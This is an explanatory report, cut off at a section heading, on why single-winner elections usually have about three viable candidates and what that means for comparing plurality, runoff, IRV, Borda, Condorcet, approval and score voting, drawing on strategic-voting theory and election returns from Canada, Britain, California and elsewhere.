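# Why most single-winner elections have about three viable candidates, and how that limits the differences between voting rules

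## Viable candidates, voting rules and the argument in brief

A single-winner election fills one office, such as a presidency, a mayoralty or one district's seat in a legislature. The ballot may list dozens of candidates, but usually only a few could win. An extreme case is the by-election (a vote to fill one vacant seat) held on 16 September 2024 in the Montreal district of LaSalle–Émard–Verdun, where the ballot listed 91 candidates. According to Elections Canada's official count, *September 16, 2024, by-elections*, the Bloc Québécois candidate took 28.2% of the vote, the Liberal 27.3% and the New Democrat 26.1%, with 653 votes separating first from third. A Conservative came fourth with 11.5%. The other 87 candidates shared about 7%, and two of them received no votes.

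The three main contenders were clear before the count. CPAC (2024), the Canadian public affairs channel, described the seat in its byelection preview as a Liberal stronghold under challenge from the Bloc and the New Democrats, with nearly 80 independents also on the ballot. On election night, the New Democrat traded first place with the other two, according to CTV News' *Trudeau loses another Liberal stronghold in Bloc Quebecois byelection victory*.

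Terrebonne, another Quebec district, had 48 candidates in April 2026 but even fewer serious contenders. The Liberal won with just over 48% of the vote, according to the radio station CJME. Q107's *Canada byelection results* described the race as a rematch with the former Bloc member, decided by a little over 700 votes. Most of the other names came from the Longest Ballot Committee, a protest against Canada's voting system. Cases like this show that being on the ballot doesn't make someone a contender, but they are poor evidence about how many serious candidates elections attract, because a protest can lengthen a ballot almost at will.

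This difference matters to a long-running dispute about voting rules. A voting rule sets what voters may write on a ballot and how the ballots determine the winner. Many reformers want voters to rank or score the candidates, expecting that the added information will produce better winners. But if only about three candidates can win, most of what a voter could say about a list of ten or 91 would not affect the outcome.

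### Seven voting rules

Under two common voting rules, each voter names one candidate. Under plurality, or first-past-the-post, the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority. Canada elects its members of parliament this way. Under a top-two runoff, if nobody wins a majority, the two leading candidates compete in a second vote. Los Angeles elects its mayor this way. In June 2026, according to the certified figures in Santa Monica Daily Press' *Election Results* (2026), Karen Bass led a field of 14 with 34.3%, ahead of Nithya Raman with 29.0% and Spencer Pratt with 25.5%. Nobody else reached 4%. Bass and Raman advanced to the second vote in November.

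Under other rules, voters rank the candidates. Instant-runoff voting (IRV), which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting, counts only first places in each round. The candidate with the fewest is eliminated, each of those ballots moves to its next surviving choice, and the process repeats until someone has a majority. The Borda count uses every position on the ballot. With k candidates, a ballot gives k−1 points to its first choice, k−2 to its second and so on down to zero, so with three candidates the points are 2, 1 and 0. The candidate with the highest total wins.

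Condorcet methods use the rankings to compare the candidates two at a time. A Condorcet winner is a candidate whom a majority prefers to each rival in these comparisons, and a Condorcet method always elects this candidate if there is one. Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose three voters rank the candidates A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Condorcet methods differ in how they break such a cycle. *A voting theory primer for rationalists*, a reform campaigner's introduction to the field, guesses that cycles arise naturally in fewer than 5% of elections.

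Approval voting and score voting let voters rate each candidate separately. Under approval voting, voters mark every candidate they accept, and the candidate with the most marks wins. Under score voting (or range voting), they give each candidate a number on a fixed scale, say 0 to 100, and the highest total wins. Approval voting is score voting with only two scores, 0 and 1. Unlike a ranking of A, B, C, a score ballot can show that a voter likes A and B almost equally but strongly dislikes C.

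Voters can fill in any of these ballots sincerely, based only on their preferences, or strategically, based also on who they think can win. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that every rule for choosing among more than two outcomes sometimes gives voters a reason to vote strategically, unless it makes one voter a dictator. So when there are three or more candidates, voters' beliefs about who can win may affect how they vote under every rule described here.

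### Counting names, effective candidates and viable candidates

A viable candidate is one who, before the votes are counted, has a real chance of winning under the voting rule in force. "A real chance" has no sharp threshold, so careful observers can disagree about how many candidates are viable. In the 2026 race for governor of California, an observer could fairly have said six before the count and three after it. California puts all candidates on one primary ballot and sends the top two to a November election, even if one of them already has a majority. On the day the primary closed, *California holds crowded primary with dozens of candidates to replace Newsom* (Austin, 2026) named six leading contenders out of about 60 candidates, most of them largely unknown to the voters. Two days later, *The race for California Governor narrows* (Lopez, 2026) described three people fighting for two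 places. Those three finished with 28.1%, 24.7% and 22.9% of the vote, and the fourth-place candidate received 10.2%.

Because chances are hard to observe, political scientists mostly work from vote shares. Their standard measure is the effective number, which Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera introduced in 1979 for counting political parties. For candidates with vote shares p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, the effective number of candidates is

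N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

If n candidates have equal shares, N equals n. If their shares are unequal, N is less than the number of candidates, because squaring shrinks a small share proportionally much more than a large one. A candidate with 40% adds 0.16 to the sum, while a candidate with 4% adds 0.0016.

In an election that splits 45/40/15, the squared vote shares are 0.2025, 0.16 and 0.0225. They add up to 0.385, so N is 1/0.385, or 2.60. A 48/46/6 split gives a sum of 0.4456 and an N of 2.24. Both values are close to the intuitive answer, a two-way race with a third candidate trailing. For a 60/10/10/10/10 split, the sum is 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40, and N is 2.50. That is between the values for the two close races, even though only one candidate ever looked likely to win. N measures how spread out the votes are, so it can't show whether anyone was close to beating the leader.

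N can also overstate the number of viable candidates. In LaSalle–Émard–Verdun, three candidates could win, but N was about 4.2 because more than 18% of the vote went to candidates who had no hope of winning.

The political scientist Gary Cox proposed a different figure, the SF ratio, which is the second loser's votes divided by the first loser's. In a plurality election, this is third place's votes divided by second place's, so a 45/40/15 result gives 15/40, or 0.375. The idea is that supporters of the third-place candidate have a reason to switch to one of the top two, and if many do, the ratio falls towards zero. If second and third place are nearly level, voters can't tell which of the two to desert, and the ratio stays near one. *Strategic voting in established and new democracies* (2009) used the ratio to compare strategic voting across 35 elections in ten countries.

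The table compares the measures. The last column is a judgement about who could have won under plurality, not the result of a formula.

| Election | Names | N | SF ratio | Viable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45/40/15 | 3 | 2.60 | 0.375 | 2 |
| 48/46/6 | 3 | 2.24 | 0.13 | 2 |
| 60/10/10/10/10 | 5 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Elmwood–Transcona, 2024 | 6 | 2.33 | 0.11 | 2 |
| LaSalle–Émard–Verdun, 2024 | 91 | 4.2 | 0.96 | 3 |

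Elmwood–Transcona, a Winnipeg district, voted on the same day as LaSalle–Émard–Verdun and under the same rule. Elections Canada recorded 48.2% for the New Democrat, 44.0% for the Conservative and 4.8% for the Liberal. The SF ratio separates the two districts well, but it fails on the lopsided race, where it is at its maximum although there was no contest, so it needs to be read alongside the winner's lead. A low ratio is also ambiguous. The Liberal's supporters in Winnipeg may have deserted, or there may never have been many of them, and we can't tell which from the returns alone.

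In the first round of a runoff, two candidates advance, so the third-place candidate is the first loser and the same reasoning applies one place further down. In the Los Angeles mayoral race, the ratio of the fourth-place vote to the third-place vote was 3.5/25.5, or 0.14, which fits a race with three serious candidates and a steep drop after them.

None of these measures identifies candidates who cannot win but still affect who does. A spoiler is a losing candidate whose removal would change the winner. The usual American example is Ralph Nader. In 2000, George W. Bush beat Al Gore in Florida by about 500 votes, and Nader won far more than that. Many people concluded that almost any rule other than plurality would have made Gore president. Nader was never viable, so a correct count of viable candidates would leave him out despite his effect on the result.

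### The argument and the objection to it

The case for thinking that voting rules differ less than the debate suggests consists of three claims:

- However long the ballot, the field of viable candidates shrinks to about three by the time people vote.
- Over three candidates, the rules described above seldom choose different winners, and the cost to voters is modest when they do.
- Ranked and score ballots therefore improve the choice of winner by less than their advocates say.

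The claim about shrinking fields can be tested against election returns. Arithmetic shows how much the rules' choices could differ with three candidates, and real ranked ballots show how often they do. The conclusion about richer ballots depends on both of these claims and on a measure of how good a winner is. This report uses effectiveness, a scale on which picking a winner at random scores 0% and always picking the candidate with the highest average utility for the voters scores 100%. A rule's effectiveness is the share of the utility gap between those two that it closes.

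*A voting theory primer for rationalists* uses the same measure, which it calls Voter Satisfaction Efficiency, and reports that in simulated elections score voting consistently outperforms approval voting, approval outperforms IRV, and IRV outperforms plurality. Its author discloses having sat on the board of the Center for Election Science, which promotes approval voting. That ranking of the rules may well be right, but the argument here is that the gaps are smaller in practice. If the gaps widen as the number of candidates grows, a simulation with many serious candidates will overstate what a city gains by changing its ballot when only three candidates are viable.

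The main objection is that the number of viable candidates depends on the voting rule. If everyone who votes for one of the two leaders in the 45/40/15 election ranks the trailing candidate second, then 55% of voters prefer that candidate to the plurality winner, and 60% prefer that candidate to the runner-up. The trailing candidate has no chance under plurality but wins under a Condorcet method if the same voters rank the candidates sincerely.

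This threatens the whole argument, because most of the evidence for small fields comes from places that use plurality. Duverger's law, the tendency of plurality elections towards two parties, suggests that plurality itself is a large part of why fields are small. According to the primer, a minor candidate can split a major party's vote and make it lose if everyone votes honestly, but strategic voters abandon minor candidates to avoid this, which keeps the major parties secure. A reformer can therefore accept the election returns and still argue that the field is small because the ballot lets voters express too little. On that view, a more expressive ballot would produce more viable candidates, and the argument would have mistaken an effect of plurality for a fixed condition.

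"About three" is a rule of thumb that no theorem establishes. Several well-known models of plurality elections have outcomes in which the third candidate loses every vote, leaving two viable candidates. In Myatt's (2007) model, voters have only private and imperfect information about who is popular, and only some of them desert the trailing candidate. This fits real results better, though a candidate who keeps some votes may still be far from able to win. The theory is less definite for runoffs. Cox (2012), in *Strategic voting in single-member dual-ballot systems*, noted that Maurice Duverger, after whom the law is named, made no specific claim about how many parties such systems should settle on. Bouton and Gratton (2015), in *Majority runoff elections*, proved that a large runoff election always has equilibria in which only two candidates receive votes, and may have another in which three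 do. Their model contains only three candidates, so it cannot show what happens to a fourth.

The number of viable candidates in real elections also varies considerably, even on a single day. In the California primary of June 2026, the incumbent secretary of state led the nearest rival by 58.7% to 36.7%. In State Senate District 24, on the same day, the top five candidates had 20.5%, 18.3%, 17.5%, 14.1% and 13.8%, so the fifth was less than five points short of a place in the runoff. Although this was a first round and the field had yet to narrow fully, it had more than three serious candidates.

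## How voters and parties narrow the field

Around 1950, the French political scientist Maurice Duverger gave two reasons why plurality voting should favour two parties, a claim now known as Duverger's law. The mechanical reason is that second place wins nothing, so a small party with support spread across a country gets a smaller share of the seats than of the votes. The psychological reason is that voters notice this and stop supporting parties that can't win. Only the psychological reason applies directly to a single office such as mayor, which has no seats to share out.

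The English lawyer Henry Droop described this idea before Duverger. He wrote in 1869 that electors usually find "their votes will be thrown away" unless they back one of the two parties really in contention (quoted in Palfrey 1989, *A Mathematical Proof of Duverger's Law*). The field also narrows before anyone votes, because some people decide not to run, donors ignore others, and parties usually nominate one candidate each.

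### When a vote for the favourite is wasted

A single vote changes the result only if the other votes leave two candidates tied or nearly tied for first place. Someone who cares only about who wins should therefore ignore every other case, however likely it is. For such voters, *Everything Is Uncertain and Uncertainty Is Everything* uses the term *strategic vote* only for a vote for someone with a better chance of winning than their favourite.

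In one example, a voter values a win by C at 10, by L at 6 and by R at 0. C–L and C–R ties each have probability p, and an L–R tie has probability p(LR).

- A vote for C gains 4 in a C–L tie, because C wins instead of L, and 10 in a C–R tie. It is worth 14p.
- A vote for L gains 6 in an L–R tie, but loses 4 in a C–L tie, because it elects L over the voter's favourite. It is worth 6·p(LR) − 4p.

Voting for L is better if 6·p(LR) − 4p is greater than 14p, which means that p(LR) must be more than 3p. So this voter should desert C once an L–R tie is more than three times as likely as each of the ties involving C. (Strictly, one vote usually turns a loss into a coin toss or a coin toss into a win. That halves all of these figures and leaves the comparison unchanged.)

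The threshold depends heavily on how much the voter likes L. If L were worth 9, an L–R tie would only have to be a third more likely than each tie involving C. If L were worth 1, an L–R tie would have to be more than 28 times as likely, because the voter would hardly care whether L or R wins.

Even a threshold of 28 is easy to meet if everyone knows how popular the candidates are. Suppose 100 people vote independently, each with a 45% chance of choosing R, a 40% chance of choosing L and a 15% chance of choosing C. L and R tie for first about 4% of the time, while C ties for first about once in 3.4 million elections, so almost anyone who prefers one leader to the other should abandon C. The ratio between these probabilities grows with the electorate.

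Few people could do this calculation, and they don't need to. *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Meir, Lev and Rosenschein, 2014) uses the same 45/40/15 split to illustrate a simpler rule. Each voter treats results close to the latest poll as possible, without giving them probabilities, and drops any candidate who would be a worse choice across those results. A supporter of the trailing candidate who thinks the two leaders might tie but the trailing candidate can't catch up will switch to the leader they prefer. In simulations, voters following this rule soon stopped changing their votes, and most votes went to two candidates. The winner was also generally better than under sincere plurality voting.

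### The M+1 rule

The same reasoning applies to elections that fill more than one seat. Cox (1994), in *Strategic Voting Equilibria under the Single Nontransferable Vote*, studied a system once used in Japan, in which each voter names one candidate and the top M candidates win seats. An equilibrium is a pattern of voting in which no voter could do better by changing their own vote. In what Cox considered the most natural equilibria, exactly M+1 candidates receive votes.

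In *Strategic Effects in Voting Systems and Duverger's Law*, Miller (2001) argues that the pressure to narrow the field comes from the contest for the last seat. When there are M seats, that contest is between the candidates in places M and M+1. If five people compete for three seats and the fifth is far behind, the fifth candidate's supporters can do more good by helping to decide whether the third or the fourth gets the last seat. With a single seat, the contest is between the two leaders.

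*Some concluding comments on strategic voting* (Cox, 1997) also applies the rule to runoffs, with M as the number of candidates who advance. Under the rule, a plurality election for one office can have at most two viable candidates, and the first round of a top-two runoff at most three. The first round of the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral race, with three serious candidates, fits this limit.

These figures are upper limits. If a district contains only one popular party, strategic voting won't create a second. The limits also depend on conditions Cox set for voters, which are summarised in Wikisum's *Cox*, student notes on the book containing this chapter. Voters must care about who wins this election rather than about building up a party for the next one. They must share expectations about which candidates are trailing. The winner must be uncertain, because otherwise nobody has a reason to desert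 a trailing candidate. And there can't be too many voters who like one candidate and see no difference between the others.

Cox derived the M+1 rule for plurality, runoffs and proportional representation, and warned that strategic voting may not concentrate the vote under other electoral institutions. The rule therefore doesn't show that approval voting or the Borda count would limit the field to two or three viable candidates.

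Even for runoffs, theorists disagree about how strongly voters concentrate their votes. Matthias Messner and Mattias Polborn looked for equilibria that survive a small chance of miscounting, and found that first-round votes almost always spread over more than two candidates. Bouton and Gratton proved that two-candidate equilibria always exist in large runoff elections, but those equilibria may not survive miscounts, so the two results are compatible. Their proof still means that a runoff will plausibly, but not necessarily, have three viable candidates.

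### Palfrey's proof and its exception

In the 100-voter calculation, C's support was fixed. But if some of C's supporters leave, the rest have even more reason to leave. Palfrey worked out where this process must end.

In Palfrey's model, three candidates compete and everyone votes. Each voter knows their own preferences and how common each type of preference is in the population, but not any other individual's preferences. Nobody votes for their last choice. A voter deserts their first choice if they value their second choice above a threshold set by the pivot probabilities. Those probabilities depend on how everyone else votes, so in equilibrium, voters' expectations about the vote must match the votes that those expectations produce.

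The central step of the proof is that, as the number of voters grows, a tie for first place between the least popular candidate and the front-runner becomes vanishingly rare compared with a tie between the top two. Once the electorate is large enough, even a supporter of the trailing candidate who has only a slight preference between the leaders does better to vote for the one they prefer. Palfrey concluded that a candidate strictly behind both rivals can't keep any fixed share of the vote as the electorate grows. A similar argument covers elections with more than three candidates.

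The proof does not determine which two candidates survive. For any pair, there is an equilibrium in which everyone votes for whichever of the two they prefer. If everyone expects a race between L and R, then C gets no votes, even if C would beat either of them head to head. Strategic voting can therefore narrow the field without keeping the best candidates. Which pair survives depends on voters' expectations, which Palfrey noted come from past results, polls and media commentary. None of these are in the model.

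The exception is a tie for second place. Suppose A has 40% of first preferences and B and C have 30% each. An A–B tie is then as likely as an A–C tie, so supporters of B and C have no reason to switch to each other's candidate. Everyone votes sincerely, and all three candidates keep their votes. Palfrey described such cases as knife-edge because the tie for second must be exact, but he thought India came close, with a dominant Congress party facing several smaller parties of roughly equal strength.

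Fey (1997), in *Stability and Coordination in Duverger's Law*, argued that equilibria in which three candidates receive votes are unstable. They require extreme coordination, and any variation in voters' beliefs leads voters towards a two-candidate outcome. For example, if a poll puts B at 31% and C at 29%, some of C's supporters move to B, the next poll shows a wider gap, and more of them move. An earlier version of the argument, *Three aspects of multicandidate competition in plurality rule elections* (Fey 1995), included a model of successive polls in which voters coordinate in this way on a particular pair of candidates.

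A near-tie among three candidates does seem unstable, but it can easily last until election day because voters need time to learn who is ahead and act on it. In LaSalle–Émard–Verdun, the three leading candidates finished nearly level.

### How quickly polls settle a race

*Trembling toward Duverger* (Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer, October 2026) examines how fast this process happens in an electorate of fixed size. At first, everyone plans to vote for their favourite. A poll then publishes each candidate's exact vote count, and all voters revise their choices at the same time.

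One vote rarely changes a known result, so most voters would have no reason to revise their votes. The model therefore assumes each voter believes that every other voter has a tiny, independent chance of switching, which game theorists call a trembling hand. A voter then looks for the most likely combination of switches that would make their own vote matter. If C is far behind, bringing C level with the front-runner takes many switches, while bringing the two leaders level with each other takes only a few. C's supporters therefore choose between the leaders.

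If the runner-up leads every lower candidate by at least four votes, then after one poll everyone votes for whichever of the top two they prefer, and nobody wants to change their vote again. The outcome is the same as a sincere runoff between the top two, although no official has eliminated anyone. With three candidates, the runner-up needs to lead the third by only two votes, or by one if the gap between the top two is an even number.

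Near-ties become rare as electorates grow. If two candidates with 30% support each are competing for second place, the chance that they finish within three votes of each other is about 3.6% with 10,000 voters and 0.36% with a million. If one of them is more popular, the chance falls much faster as the electorate grows.

When the race for second place is close enough, a candidate can lose every original supporter, win them back, and be elected. In one of the paper's examples, nine voters split 4–3–2 between A, B and C. C's two supporters move to B, whom they like almost as much. At the same moment, B's three supporters see C just behind B and move to A, whom they like almost as much as B. The count is now 7–2–0. With C no longer a threat, B's original supporters return, and B wins 5–4.

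Other close races never settle. Weigel and colleagues constructed a six-voter election in which A and B take turns as sole leader, with a three-way tie returning every fourth round. Larger electorates allow longer cycles, with no upper limit. An election with 27 voters, for example, can cycle through five different polls. These cycles depend on all voters revising at once, and Weigel and colleagues leave open whether they also occur when voters revise one at a time.

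The four-vote threshold assumes a poll that counts every voter exactly and voters who treat that count as almost certain, so it shouldn't be read as a prediction about real elections. Real polls use a small sample and can miss by several points, so voters learn very little about who is second from a poll with one candidate at 30% and another at 29%. The more useful lesson is that voters can do most of their coordinating in response to the first poll if its result is clear. Weigel and colleagues cautiously suggest that repeated polls in a close three-way race may cause swings back and forth instead of settling it.

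### Candidates, donors and parties

*Duverger's Law Without Strategic Voting* argues that strategic candidates are enough to explain Duverger's law, even if voters aren't strategic. It offers this alternative explanation because several empirical studies had questioned how much strategic voting occurs.

An example from Duverger shows that candidates and parties have a reason to narrow the field before voters do. A district has 100,000 moderate voters and 80,000 radical ones. If two moderate parties and one radical party run, the radical party wins unless one of the moderate parties gets fewer than 20,000 votes. The moderate parties can avoid this by merging or by agreeing that one will not run. Either way, only two candidates run, and every voter can vote sincerely.

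The field also narrows before campaigning begins, because a potential third candidate who expects voters to desert has little reason to spend a year campaigning. According to Wikisum, Cox thought this deterrent works only if people deciding whether to run, often many months before the vote, can already tell who will be viable and care mainly about winning this time. When nobody knows who the leaders will be, too many people enter.

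Established parties can also take positions that leave little room for newcomers. Palfrey describes an earlier model of his in which two parties stand on either side of the centre, far enough apart to limit the space outside them and close enough to limit the space between them. No third party can enter and win, even though every voter votes sincerely. *Electoral Competition with Entry* also finds an equilibrium that keeps additional parties out, and uses it to define conditions under which Duverger's law should hold.

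*Replicating Electoral Success* (Tomlinson, Namjoshi and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from a model in which candidates have no foresight and copy the positions of earlier plurality winners. Positions converge on the centre when each election has two, three or four candidates. With five or more, they don't, and simulations tend to produce two clusters, one on each side of the centre. A moderate in a crowded field loses votes to rivals on both the left and the right, which helps candidates at the edge of the crowd. Because the model fixes the number of candidates in advance, it can explain why there are two camps but not why only two or three candidates are serious.

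Early in a race, donors and party leaders narrow the field further. Cox, in Wikisum's summary, suggested that their expectations may matter more than those of ordinary voters, because their decisions about whom to fund and support largely determine which candidates the public sees as viable. A candidate without money stays unknown, so they poll badly and then find it harder to raise money.

A major party's label is similarly valuable because it brings habitual votes and marks the candidate as viable. An ambitious outsider may therefore do better by seeking a major party's nomination than by starting a new party, especially if the nomination process is open to outsiders. American primaries are unusually open, and they eliminate many candidates. Seventeen well-known candidates sought the Republican presidential nomination in 2016, and one appeared on the November ballot as the nominee.

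A primary is also a single-winner contest, but its candidates share a party label, so voters can't use the label to tell which candidates are serious contenders. A two-way race in November may follow a primary that any of five people could have won. Counting only the November candidates would then miss much of the choice voters had, and perhaps the stage at which the voting rule mattered most.

Some candidates enter a race and then withdraw. Pete Buttigieg and Amy Klobuchar ended their campaigns for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination in the two days before Super Tuesday, when many states hold primaries, and both endorsed Joe Biden. In French legislative elections, more than two candidates can qualify for the second round. In 2024, more than 200 candidates who had qualified withdrew, mostly to avoid splitting the vote against the far-right National Rally. In both cases, the withdrawals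 quickly narrowed the field, which Palfrey's voters would have had to do by deserting weaker candidates.

Over longer periods, whole parties enter and leave. *A Dynamic Duverger's Law* predicts that the number of parties varies less over time under plurality than under proportional representation, and reports extensive evidence for this. Its model allows plurality to have more parties than proportional representation at any given moment, so a single election would be weak evidence for or against the law, whether it had two serious parties or four.

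### Why a third candidate often survives

If voters and parties narrowed the field perfectly, third candidates would get almost no votes, but many get far more. The simplest explanation is that some people vote expressively. They want to support the candidate they agree with, largely regardless of their chance of affecting the outcome, so they don't switch even when that candidate polls badly. Strategic voters may also stay with a third candidate if the winner is certain, since switching would gain them nothing.

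Candidates can also stay viable because voters disagree about who is second. In Myatt's example, New York's 1970 Senate election, the conservative James Buckley won with about 39% of the vote while two more liberal candidates, Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, split most of the rest, with about 37% and 24%. Ottinger's and Goodell's supporters had a strong reason to unite behind one candidate, but too few did.

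In Palfrey's model, voters know the overall distribution of preferences, so they agree about who is trailing. In Myatt's, they have only conversations and imperfectly observed polls, and strategic voting by other people makes a voter less inclined to vote strategically. If most people react strongly to signs that one challenger is ahead, even a small advantage in real popularity attracts enough votes to put that challenger in contention. The situations in which each challenger is one vote short of winning therefore look much alike, and a voter with imprecise information can't easily tell them apart. This weakens the incentive to desert the trailing challenger, so desertion stops before that challenger loses all support.

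Uncertainty about C's support weakens the 100-voter calculation considerably. The odds there were extreme because everyone knew that C had 15%. If voters think C might have 15% or 35%, most of the chance of a tie involving C comes from the possibility that the polls are wrong, and adding voters doesn't remove that possibility.

Even when only some voters desert weaker candidates, they can change many results. *On the theory of strategic voting* calibrates its model to the British general election of 1997 and suggests that the Conservatives may have lost nearly 50 seats because of strategic voting. *Strategic voting under conditions of uncertainty* uses a computer simulation of individual voters and also finds that more than two parties can survive under plurality when information is poor.

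Regional strength is another reason a district may have a third candidate. Duverger's law concerns individual districts, so the two main parties can differ from one part of a country to another. Palfrey points to Canada, where different pairs of parties have dominated different provinces. A party that leads in one region can use its money, staff and familiar name to run candidates where it is third. Voters there may also want to help the party nationally, a motive that single-district models leave out.

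Finally, some candidates and parties run for future gain. They may hope to replace a major party eventually, or to make one adopt their policies by threatening to take its votes. Wikisum gives the example of Ross Perot's supporters, some of whom backed a sure loser to build support for later. Polls showing their candidate in third place won't convince these voters that their votes are wasted.

### How many voters act strategically

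Estimates of strategic voting run from a few percent to more than 80%. Most of that range comes from what the researchers count.

In a 2013 study of a Japanese general election, Kei Kawai and Yasutora Watanabe defined strategic voters as those who consider the chance of affecting the result, whether or not it changes their vote. By that definition, between 63% and 85% of voters were strategic, but only 1.4% to 4.2% of those strategic voters chose someone other than their favourite, which Kawai and Watanabe called misaligned voting. Most people's favourite is already one of the leading candidates, so a strategic voter usually votes the same way as a sincere one.

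Jörg Spenkuch studied how many German voters desert a favourite candidate who is out of contention. Germans cast one vote for a party list, which counts towards a proportional share of seats, and another for a district candidate, who needs a plurality. A supporter of a small party can therefore help the party with the list vote and still choose between the leading candidates in the district. Spenkuch found that about a third of the voters who had something to gain by deserting their favourite did so. Because this share covers only those voters, it can't be compared directly with either of the Japanese figures.

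*Strategic voting in German constituencies* (Herrmann 2008) used surveys from the 1998 and 2002 elections and also found that voters behave strategically when they have a chance of influencing the district result. Surveys from four British general elections suggest that about 11% of all votes were strategic. That estimate allows for voters with more than one strategic option, including some whose best option isn't one of the top candidates. Andrew Eggers and Nick Vivyan later measured how strongly British voters respond to the likely benefit of a strategic vote, instead of sorting them into two types, and found that older and richer voters respond more.

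Of these figures, Spenkuch's is the most useful for estimating what happens to a trailing candidate. If, in line with that figure, a third of C's supporters in the 45/40/15 election desert and divide evenly between the leaders, the result becomes 47.5/42.5/10, and the effective number of candidates falls only from 2.60 to 2.40. C is further from winning than before, but still has 10% of the vote when the leaders are five points apart.

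## What election returns show about the number of serious candidates

Published values of N, the effective number of candidates, often come from national party totals, which usually overstate how many candidates compete in each race. Suppose a country has two districts of equal size. Parties A and B split the first 50/50, and parties C and D split the second 50/50. N is 2 in each district, but each party has 25% of the national vote, so N is 4 nationally.

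India is an extreme case, with a national N that averaged 6.27 in elections from 1991 to 2019, according to the American political blog Outside the Beltway. Over longer periods, the national N averaged 3.28 in Canada, 2.95 in the United Kingdom and 2.07 in the United States. Many Indian parties compete seriously in only one or two states, so voters in Tamil Nadu and Punjab may be choosing between largely different parties. Few of these voters face six serious candidates, so we need results for individual districts to test the figure of "about three".

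### Single-seat districts in 53 countries

*Was Duverger Correct?* (Singer 2012) analysed 6,745 single-seat contests in 53 democracies. Some used plurality, some required a majority, and some were part of mixed systems, which combine single-seat districts with party lists.

Singer looked mainly at the vote shares of parties in third place or lower, because the effective number of parties (N) can be close to two even when a third party has substantial support. A 57/23/20 result has an N of 2.4 and would normally count as two-party competition, even though one voter in five chose the third party.

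Under plurality, the top two parties generally received more than 90% of the vote, and parties in fourth place or lower received very little. If two candidates share at least 90% of the vote, N can't be more than 1/(0.45² + 0.45²), or about 2.5. Outside Canada, India and the United Kingdom, the top two reached 90% in 72% of plurality contests, so N was below 2.5 in at least that many.

In Canada, India and the United Kingdom, the top two candidates together reached 90% of the vote in only 18% of contests. On average, first place took 49%, second 30%, third 13% and everyone else 7%. A district with exactly those shares has an N of about 2.9, but the third candidate is 36 points behind the winner and has no chance. Even the runner-up is 19 points behind. An N near three therefore doesn't establish that three candidates are viable, because it can also occur in a safe seat where the opposition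 vote is split.

Third parties in these countries matter more for their effect on who wins. Singer counted the districts where the third party's vote was larger than the gap between the top two. In those districts, the third party's supporters could have elected the runner-up if they had all switched.

| Country | Districts where third place exceeded the winning margin |
|---|---|
| United States | 1.4% |
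| Canada | 30% |
| United Kingdom | 36% |
| India | 43% |
| Nepal | 75% |

These are upper limits on how often switching could have changed the result because, as Singer points out about a similar measure, some supporters of small parties prefer the winner or don't care which of the top two wins. Still, the difference between 1.4% and 30% or more is large enough to make American results a poor guide to plurality elections elsewhere.

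The number of parties competing in a district also depends on factors outside it. In the single-seat districts of mixed systems, third place averaged only 11% of the vote, but parties in fourth place or lower together averaged 12%, compared with 7% in Canada, India and the United Kingdom. A party that can win seats from a national list has reason to run losing candidates in districts because they give it local publicity. Singer also found that ethnic divisions affect how many parties receive votes, even under plurality.

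Singer left out Papua New Guinea because it was so far from the pattern in other plurality countries. It used plurality from independence in 1975 until the early 2000s. Dozens of candidates often ran for one seat, and many winners had less than 20% of the vote. Most candidates relied on their own clan, whose members had little interest in choosing between candidates from other clans. Cox's conditions for strategic voting exclude cases with many such voters, so this exception is consistent with his theory. But it shows that plurality doesn't shrink the field by itself, because the effect also depends on how voters and parties behave.

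### The United States, Canada and Britain

Elections to the US House of Representatives come close to a pure two-party pattern, but plurality voting may not be the only cause. LSE Blogs lists other features of American politics that could have the same effect, including a presidential system, open party primaries, and weak limits on campaign spending.

Canada has more parties, though their number can fall. Three or four parties have traditionally received at least 5% of the vote in most districts. In the 2025 federal election, the New Democrats' national share fell to about 6%, from nearly 18% in 2021, as many of their supporters moved to the Liberals. The national N was 2.70, according to *What can the Effective Number of Parties tell us* by the Electoral Reform Society, which campaigns for proportional representation in Britain. The postwar average is 3.28.

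British voters have moved in the opposite direction. The average N in a constituency was 3.4 in the July 2024 general election, compared with 2.4 across other years, according to an analysis by Hannah Bunting described in the University of Exeter's *Small changes in turnout could substantially alter election results in the future* (2025). More than three quarters of constituencies had at least three effective parties. For Great Britain as a whole, N rose from 3.1 in 2019 to 4.5 in 2024, according to *Fragmented and Dealigned*, by Jennings, Furlong and colleagues. The national figure for 2024 was more than one party above the constituency average.

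In the UK's 2024 general election, candidates won with much smaller shares of the vote than usual. The Electoral Reform Society's *A System Out of Step* (2024) found that the winner had less than half the vote in 554 of 650 constituencies. According to the teaching site tutor2u, 99 members of parliament won with 35% or less, compared with only one in 2019, and the average share was 15% for third place and 8% for fourth. Labour and the Conservatives took the top two places in 306 constituencies, down from 432 in 1997, according to *2024 general election was ‘historically disproportional and volatile’, says new report* (2024). So even where only two candidates were serious, they were often not the Labour and Conservative candidates.

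A typical British constituency probably did not have three viable candidates in 2024. The number of three-way marginals, where three parties finished close together, rose from 17 in 2019 to more than 100 in 2024, according to the University of Exeter, but that is still only about one constituency in six. In many of the others, N was above three because a Green, a Reform UK candidate and a Liberal Democrat each took a modest share behind two leaders.

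Counting close finishes may somewhat understate the number of viable candidates, though, because viability depends on what could have happened before the votes came in. Support was changing quickly and there were few polls of individual constituencies, so a party that finished 15 points behind may have had a real chance a month earlier. A few constituencies had more than three serious candidates however you count them. In South West Norfolk, where N was 4.7, Labour beat the former prime minister Liz Truss by 26.7% to 25.3%, with Reform UK on 22.5% and an independent on 14.2%.

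By-elections since 2024 suggest that voters can still narrow the field when they know who is ahead. In May 2025, Reform UK beat Labour by six votes in Runcorn and Helsby. Each had 38.7%, and no other party had more than about 7%. N was 3.2, although only two candidates were close to winning. In October 2025, a by-election for the Welsh parliament in Caerphilly became a contest between Plaid Cymru, with 47%, and Reform UK, with 36%. Labour, which had won the seat with 46% in 2021, fell to 11%. By-elections attract unusual attention and campaigning, so voters in a general election would probably coordinate less well. But these results show that individual seats can have two-way races even when five parties are competitive in national polls.

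### Presidents elected by plurality and by runoff

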